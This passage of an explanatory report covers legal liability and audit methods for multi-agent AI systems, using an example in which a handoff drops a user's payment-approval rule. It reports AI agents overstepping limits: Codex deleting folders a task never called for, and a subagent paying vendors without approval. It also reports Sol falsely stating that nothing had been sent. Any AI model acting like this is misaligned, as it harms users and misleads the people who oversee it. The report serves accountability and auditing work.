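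The firm's claim still depends heavily on its contract with the builder. Many US courts don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between businesses that could have dealt with the risk in a contract. The firm probably has no contract with the model providers. It has a strong case if the builder promised that the system would never pay without approval, but it may recover nothing if the builder promised only a service that "may make mistakes".

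The difference between the two versions matters most when the builder tries to recover its own losses. If the brief was incomplete, the downstream model's provider can reply that its model followed instructions. If the brief was complete, the rewriter's provider has done nothing wrong. Either provider can also argue that it never promised perfect output and that the builder should have planned for errors. The companies need the exact text of the handoff to make any of these arguments.

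A weakened rule is harder to classify. If the brief said that the user "would like to look them over if time allows", the rewriter turned a condition into advice, but a careful subagent would probably have asked before sending money. A court could reasonably find that both models contributed, and it would still have to consider why the builder let a payment depend on such a sentence.

The user deserves the least blame in either version, because the request was clear and nobody showed the user the brief. That could change if the system had shown the user the full brief and the user had accepted it, although a short list of rules would be a fairer test of consent than a page of text.

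### Does granting full access mean accepting the risk?

Suppliers can argue that users knew the risks. Some lawyers take a similar view of contracts that AI agents accept. *Artificial acceptance*, by the law firm Cripps, treats an AI system as an instrument of its user, who has to accept the risk of using a tool with some autonomy. The suppliers' argument seems stronger when the user has switched off a safeguard. Most of the people whose files Codex deleted had done so by giving it full access.

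Xu and colleagues object that the user's request "had never authorized" full access. The user had asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and being able to delete other folders did not give it permission to do so. Agency law makes much the same distinction. A homeowner who gives a cleaner the keys to every room hasn't authorised the cleaner to throw out the furniture, even if handing over all the keys was careless.

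Accepting a risk also normally requires knowing about it. OpenAI had warned in GPT-5.6 Sol's system card that the model could go beyond what users intended and take destructive actions a task didn't call for. The warning helps OpenAI only if users could be expected to read it, and it also shows that OpenAI knew of the danger before the deletions. OpenAI's view that the deletions shouldn't happen even with full access makes it harder to argue that users had agreed to them.

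A user who chose full access could still receive less compensation, because the Product Liability Directive lets a court reduce it if the injured person was also at fault. This seems better than treating the choice as complete consent, because the court can compare the user's carelessness with the supplier's.

Suppliers also limit their liability in their terms. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for US consumers, for instance, offered its services "as is" and capped the company's liability at 100 dollars or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone on a cheap subscription, a cap like this would cover very little of a serious loss. Such terms can't limit claims by injured people under the European Union's new product rules, but those rules don't cover the payments firm. Courts generally enforce these caps between US businesses, with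 exceptions for conduct such as fraud.

### Who should bear the loss?

Making the deployer liable is the simplest option. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) supports a version of this. It holds that whoever receives something from an earlier step is responsible for choosing to act on it, and that the agent's owner is ultimately responsible. If the deployer is liable, an outsider such as Moffatt knows whom to sue without understanding the pipeline. The deployer also chose to use agents and benefits from them, so it has a reason to choose suppliers carefully and buy insurance.

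The weakness of this view is that the deployer often can't see or change the step that failed. The subagent told to "Process Friday's vendor payments" had no reason in its brief to refuse, and the firm never saw that brief. If the deployer always pays for the harm, the builder has less reason to fix the handoff, except to keep its customers. A small firm could also become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure it had little control over.

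Economists who study law often favour placing liability on the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. In the payments example, this is probably the builder, because only the builder could have added re-anchoring to the pipeline, and *MasDrift* found that re-anchoring reduced unauthorised actions at a modest cost. But the firm could also have asked its bank to hold every payment until an employee released it, which might have been cheaper. The parties might need a long trial to settle which precaution was cheaper, and a victim who lost 4,800 dollars can't afford one.

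Shared liability avoids that problem if the victim can collect the full amount from any responsible company. The companies, which have the records and the technical knowledge, then have to work out their shares. But a company with a minor role may have to pay the full amount if the others are bankrupt. The Directive offers limited relief by letting a small software supplier and the manufacturer agree that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from the supplier.

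For outsiders, joint liability or liability for the deployer seems preferable, because neither requires the victim to trace a chain of handoffs. Among the companies, it makes more sense to divide the cost according to who could have prevented the error. The builder would then bear most of it in both versions of the payments example. However, the companies' contracts will often already determine how the cost is divided. If a builder caps its liability to customers and accepts a similar cap from its model providers, the deployer bears most of a large loss, whichever model dropped or ignored the rule.

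## How can a handoff be audited?

Every company in the payments dispute would need the exact text of the handoff. Tools for tracing agents often leave this text out by default, so an audit depends on someone having turned on recording before anything goes wrong.

### The minimum record

| What to record | In the payments example | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|---|
| The original request, word for word | "Prepare Friday's vendor payments, none above 5,000 dollars, and send nothing until I approve" | What the user allowed |
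| The exact handoff at every hop | "Process Friday's vendor payments under 5,000 dollars" | Where the wording changed |
| The rewriter's version and hidden instructions | The orchestrator's model, system prompt and saved memories | Where an addition came from |
| Everything the downstream model could see | The subagent's system prompt, tools and files | Whether it could have known about the approval rule |
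| The action and its effect | The payment command and the bank's record of the transfer | What happened to the money |
| Who logged each entry | The payment software or the subagent | How far to trust the entry |

An audit would need more than a summary of the handoff, since the summary would be another rewrite. *CARE* (2026), which describes customer-service agents in commercial use, also collects recent changes to the prompts and tools. It warns against blaming a change merely because it happened around the time of the failure.

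### Who should write the log?

An agent's account of its own work can be wrong, like Sol's false report in *MasDrift* that nobody had sent the child's immunisation record.

Li and Wang don't rely on such reports in their bank benchmark. The software that runs the agents' tools logs every call automatically. The code that connects the agents adds the name of the agent that made the call, so no agent can omit a call or attribute it to another.

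The checker repeats the logged calls in order on a fresh copy of the environment and tests each rule against the state of the environment at each call. Suppose the subagent pays the vendors at four o'clock and the user approves the batch at five. By evening, the database contains a paid batch and an approval, which looks fine. Repeating the calls would show that the approval came after the payment.

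A successful tool call doesn't prove that the intended change happened either. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to widen the channels in a cooling plate from 1.5 to 1.6 millimetres. The design program saves the file and reports success, but the channels are still 1.5 millimetres wide. Similarly, a payment tool may return "accepted" when the bank has only queued the transfer, so the log also needs the bank's record.

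For handoffs between engineering agents, the same paper recommends a fixed reference to the exact version of the file, a description of what actually changed, and a list of unresolved questions. The receiving agent should check these for itself. The researchers tested this design proposal only at the level of software interfaces.

The payment software can log who called it, but not what the caller had read. The code that delivers the handoff has to record that. The builder usually runs this code and may later be a defendant, so the deployer has a good reason to keep its own copy of the record.

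### What do tracing standards capture?

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for the data programs record about their own operation. Such a record is called a *trace*, and each operation in it, such as a call to a model, is a *span*. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers an agent's name and version, the model used, settings such as temperature, and token counts.

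OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises tracing software not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. It also makes recording tool arguments and results optional. With the default settings, a trace of the payments example could show that an orchestrator called a subagent and that the subagent used the payment tool, but it would not contain the request, the handoff or the amount paid.

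Turning on the optional fields fills most of these gaps, but the tracing software may still shorten long messages. This could remove a constraint that comes at the end, such as the approval rule in the payments request. The conventions also have no field that links a handoff to the user's original request or lists the constraints the handoff should contain. Developers can add their own fields, but other companies' tools may not be able to read them.

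These conventions are still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, labelled them "Development", and had made no official release there by August 21.

Even connecting a subagent to its caller can be difficult. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a proposal from the developers of the web publishing system Drupal, mentions a trail that someone had to reconstruct by hand. The proposal would give all the steps of a conversation a shared identifier. It postpones recording each subagent's span as a child of its caller's span, partly because that would change existing dashboards. With the shared identifier, an auditor could find a conversation's handoffs together but might still have to work out which agent briefed which.

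### Comparing the request with every handoff

Once the record exists, an auditor can look for the first change in four steps:

1. Split the original request into separate items, before reading any handoff.
2. Mark each item as preserved, weakened or absent in every handoff.
3. Mark anything new as added, and check whether the user supplied it somewhere else.
4. For each item, find the earliest hop where its mark changes.

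The labels "preserved", "weakened" and "absent" come from Xu and colleagues, who also count an item as weakened if a handoff gives an agent wider permission than the user did.

Suppose the payments request is handed off twice. The orchestrator writes to a finance supervisor, "Prepare Friday's vendor payments, none above 5,000 dollars. The user would like to look them over if time allows." The supervisor then writes to the payments subagent, "Process Friday's vendor payments under 5,000 dollars, starting with vendors who offer early-payment discounts."

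| Item | First handoff | Second handoff | First change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday's vendor payments | Preserved | Preserved | None |
| Prepare them only | Preserved | Weakened | Second hop |
| None above 5,000 dollars | Preserved | Preserved, slightly stricter | None |
| Send nothing until the user approves | Weakened | Absent | First hop |
| Start with vendors who offer discounts | Not present | Added | Second hop |

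An auditor has to compare each handoff with the original request. The orchestrator had already turned a condition in that request into an optional remark about looking things over "if time allows". If the auditor compared the second handoff only with the first, the supervisor would seem to have dropped only that optional remark. The supervisor is still partly at fault, because its word "process" widened the permission.

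The labels can miss a change in the spending ceiling that matters in practice. Wording the ceiling as "under 5,000 dollars" gives the subagent no extra authority, so it counts as preserved, but a vendor who is owed exactly 5,000 dollars won't get paid. A short note beside the label is probably better than a longer list of labels.

Auditors also need written definitions. The five models that judged Sun and colleagues' handoffs agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time on whether a handoff still identified who had to give approval. They therefore probably disagreed with the automatic check because they had a different idea of what counts as identifying someone.

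### Replaying the handoff

The comparison shows that the approval rule disappeared, but the subagent might have paid the vendors even if it had received the rule. To find out, an auditor can rerun the subagent on the original request, the actual handoff, and the handoff with the missing rule restored. The model version, system prompt and tools have to stay the same, except that the payment tool should be a copy that can't move money.

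| Original request | Actual handoff | Repaired handoff | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Pays | Waits | Rewriting fault |
| Pays | Pays | Pays | Execution fault |
| Pays | Pays | Waits | The model needs a clearer rule than the user's own wording |
| Waits | Pays | Pays | The repair missed something else that encourages payment |
| Waits | Waits | Waits | No wrong action, but the handoff may still be damaged |

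GPT-5-mini fit the third row in *Facts Without Rules*, where an explicit handoff protected secrets better than the original exchange did. In such a case, the downstream model failed to follow the original wording, and the rewriter failed to clarify it.

Each version needs several runs because a model can act differently on the same text. Suppose the model paid in 17 of 20 runs with the actual handoff. If it paid in only 1 of 20 with the original request and 1 of 20 with the repaired handoff, the rewriting probably caused the payments. If those counts were 16 and 15 instead, the problem is probably in how the model carried out the request.

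Sun and colleagues used the same basic method when they replayed damaged handoffs with and without repairs.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody should blame an agent's history for a failure without running an experiment. A transcript can show that a rule was missing, but not that its absence caused the failure. They recommend saving the system's state partway through a run, changing only the suspect part of the history, and letting the agent continue.

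Another proposed test is to add a placebo to the damaged handoff, using harmless text as long as the repair. A repaired handoff is usually longer than the damaged one, and the added length could itself affect the result. If adding a sentence about the office's opening hours also stopped the payments, the missing approval rule would be a less convincing explanation for them.

The replay has to start before the error changed anything else. If it starts after the vendors were paid, the subagent gets a perfect handoff alongside a database full of completed payments, a situation that never occurred.

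It is easy to leave something out when saving the state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the environment. The five copies restored from each state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 replays matched the original.

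An auditor should therefore replay the unedited handoff first and check that it reproduces what happened. An exact match may be impossible for models that a provider hosts, so the auditor would need to compare rates over many runs. *CARE* varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately where feasible, and labels the cause "unknown" if the replays can't isolate it.

### What final outcomes miss

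In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment, every replay received the same final grade, even those that diverged along the way. Checking only the grades would not have revealed any problem with the saved states.

Damaged handoffs can be just as hard to notice. In *MasDrift*'s peer networks, at least 93.8 per cent of the constraint losses didn't lead to an unauthorised action, so someone who reviewed only those actions would have missed almost all the handoffs that had lost the user's rule. In one of Sun and colleagues' conditions, half of the handoffs weakened the blocker, but the next agent chose a forbidden action in only 1.4 per cent of runs.

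Such near misses are still worth finding, because the next agent may be less careful, as the cheaper workers beneath Sol were.

### Can software find the faulty step?

Researchers have tried to automate part of this work under the name *failure attribution*. The software reads the record of a failed run and identifies the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is usually the earliest error that led to the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that identifying the agent is easier than identifying the step, because an agent may act several times in a run and a guess can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

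*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. According to *FALAT* (2026), it has 184 failed runs from 127 systems, labelled by people. The best results in 2025 were 53.5 per cent accuracy for the agent and only 14.2 per cent for the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

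Labelling long runs by hand is slow, so a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, uses artificially created failures. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark's designers put one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified the exact step containing the error in 90.9 per cent of the 6,257 text-only runs in this collection. Its method represents each step by its words and word fragments, and learns from pairs of steps in the same run which one is more likely to contain the error. It then selects the highest-scoring step. Checking a typical run takes about 9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

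On failures that had occurred naturally, the results were much worse:

| Test | Failed runs | Average steps per run | Exact step found (%) | Random guess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro, inserted errors | 6,257 | 6 | 90.9 | 31 |
| Who&When subset, natural errors | 126 | 9 | 37.5 | 12 |
| TraceElephant, natural errors | 218 | 27 | 27.1 | 9 |

Longer runs explain part of the drop, since there are more steps to choose from. But the first two rows have runs of fairly similar length, so inserted errors are probably also easier to recognise. RecordRoute still found 86.8 per cent of them when Duan and colleagues removed the task description and masked the content words, so it may have partly learned what an inserted error looks like. *BLADE* (2026), another study that used Who&When Pro, had to remove background data that revealed where the errors were.

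RecordRoute also did poorly on inserted errors from agent frameworks that it had not seen in training. It found the right step in 49.0 per cent of those runs, slightly below the 49.4 per cent achieved by always guessing the last step. A company with its own agent framework would therefore probably need labelled failures from that framework before it could rely on this method.

The results don't show how well the strongest current models would do. On TraceElephant, RecordRoute's best competitor was Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model with no training on the benchmark. It found 23.9 per cent of the errors, and the two differed by only seven runs. Using more computing power doesn't guarantee better results, since *CoLFA* (2026) notes that methods that search for suspicious steps and then verify them use more tokens for limited gains.

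These tools are more useful for making a shortlist. On the Who&When subset, RecordRoute ranked the correct step in its top three in 77.8 per cent of runs. An auditor could replay those three steps instead of all nine. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced TraceElephant, gives another reason to check early handoffs. In hand-designed systems, the decisive errors were concentrated in the first steps, where the orchestrator planned and assigned the work.

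None of the benchmarks is designed to find near misses, because they contain only failed runs. They could also leave an unauthorised payment undetected if the task counted as complete once the vendors were paid. The item-by-item comparison avoids this limitation because it starts from the request.

### How many handoffs should an auditor check?

Suppose an auditor examines 300 handoffs chosen at random and finds no lost constraints. If the true rate of loss is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 per cent:

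*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

So the true rate could be almost 1 per cent. A quick approximation of this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of handoffs checked. In a system with 10,000 handoffs a day, a 1 per cent rate would mean about 100 losses a day. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the auditor would need to check about 3,000 handoffs without finding a loss.

The calculation assumes that the handoffs are independent and that the auditor never misses a loss. Three hundred handoffs from ten long sessions would provide much less information, because one badly written system prompt could affect all the handoffs in a session.

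Reading thousands of handoffs takes a long time, so the auditor may use a model as a judge. *MasDrift*'s judge had a *precision* of 96.15 per cent, meaning the share of its flags that were correct, and a *recall* of 83.33 per cent, meaning the share of real losses that it flagged. If it flags 10 per cent of handoffs, the estimated true rate is

0.10 × 0.9615 / 0.8333 ≈ 0.115,

or about 11.5 per cent. In 1,000 handoffs, the judge would raise 100 flags, of which about 96 would be correct. Those 96 would be five sixths of all the losses, so there would be about 115 losses in total, including 19 that the judge missed.

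This estimate is right only if the judge's precision and recall are the same on the new sample, and precision often isn't. Xu and colleagues tested the judge on 132 runs, and their published percentages imply 50 correct flags, 2 false alarms, 10 missed losses and 70 runs correctly passed. About 45 per cent of the 132 runs had lost a constraint. When losses are rarer, there are more intact handoffs that the judge could wrongly flag, so a smaller share of its flags will be correct.

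It may be safer to assume that the false-alarm rate carries over, which was 2 in 72, or 2.8 per cent. The flagged share then consists of real losses that the judge caught and intact handoffs that it flagged by mistake:

0.10 = 0.833*p* + 0.028(1 − *p*).

This gives *p* ≈ 0.090 and implies a precision of only about 75 per cent. But with so few labelled runs, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be nearly 10 per cent, in which case almost every flag could be false.

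The best remedy is for people to check some of the judge's work on the company's own handoffs. They need to read a random selection of the handoffs it passed as well as those it flagged, because the flagged ones don't show what it misses. Missed losses also raise the upper bound calculated earlier. If a judge with 83 per cent recall raised no flags in 300 handoffs, the bound would be about 1.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

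### What should a company keep, and what should users see?

A complete audit log contains the information that some handoffs are supposed to withhold. If an assistant tells a meeting coordinator only that someone is unavailable, the log still contains the original message, which mentions an immigration lawyer. Anyone who can read the log can see what the assistant withheld from the coordinator.

The volume can also grow quickly, because deep hierarchies make many more tool calls than a single agent, and every message and result adds text.

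OpenTelemetry describes two ways to keep the text. Developers can put it directly in the trace, which suits test environments. For live systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace. An engineer investigating a slow response can then check the timings without seeing anyone's bank details. The company still has to decide who may read the stored text and when to delete it, subject to any legal duty to keep records.

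A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full record for every irreversible action, such as a payment or a deletion, and for a random sample of everything else. The auditor should analyse the two groups separately, because a rate from payments alone doesn't describe ordinary handoffs. The system must also save the text before it acts, since nobody knows in advance which handoff will cause a dispute.

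Users need to see much less than auditors do. An image service can reasonably show the whole rewritten prompt, as Microsoft did with the revised_prompt field, but few people would read every handoff in an agent system with dozens of them. A better display there would list the user's constraints and mark any that a handoff had weakened, omitted or added to. For instance, before the subagent paid Friday's vendors, the screen could show "The payments agent did not receive your approval rule" next to the amount and a button to stop the payment.

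This display should come from the recorded text and the pending command, because an orchestrator that dropped the rule could easily leave it out of its own summary too. Users who want the full handoffs can still see them, except for parts that would reveal another person's information. A provider that wants to keep its hidden instructions private could still give them to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement.
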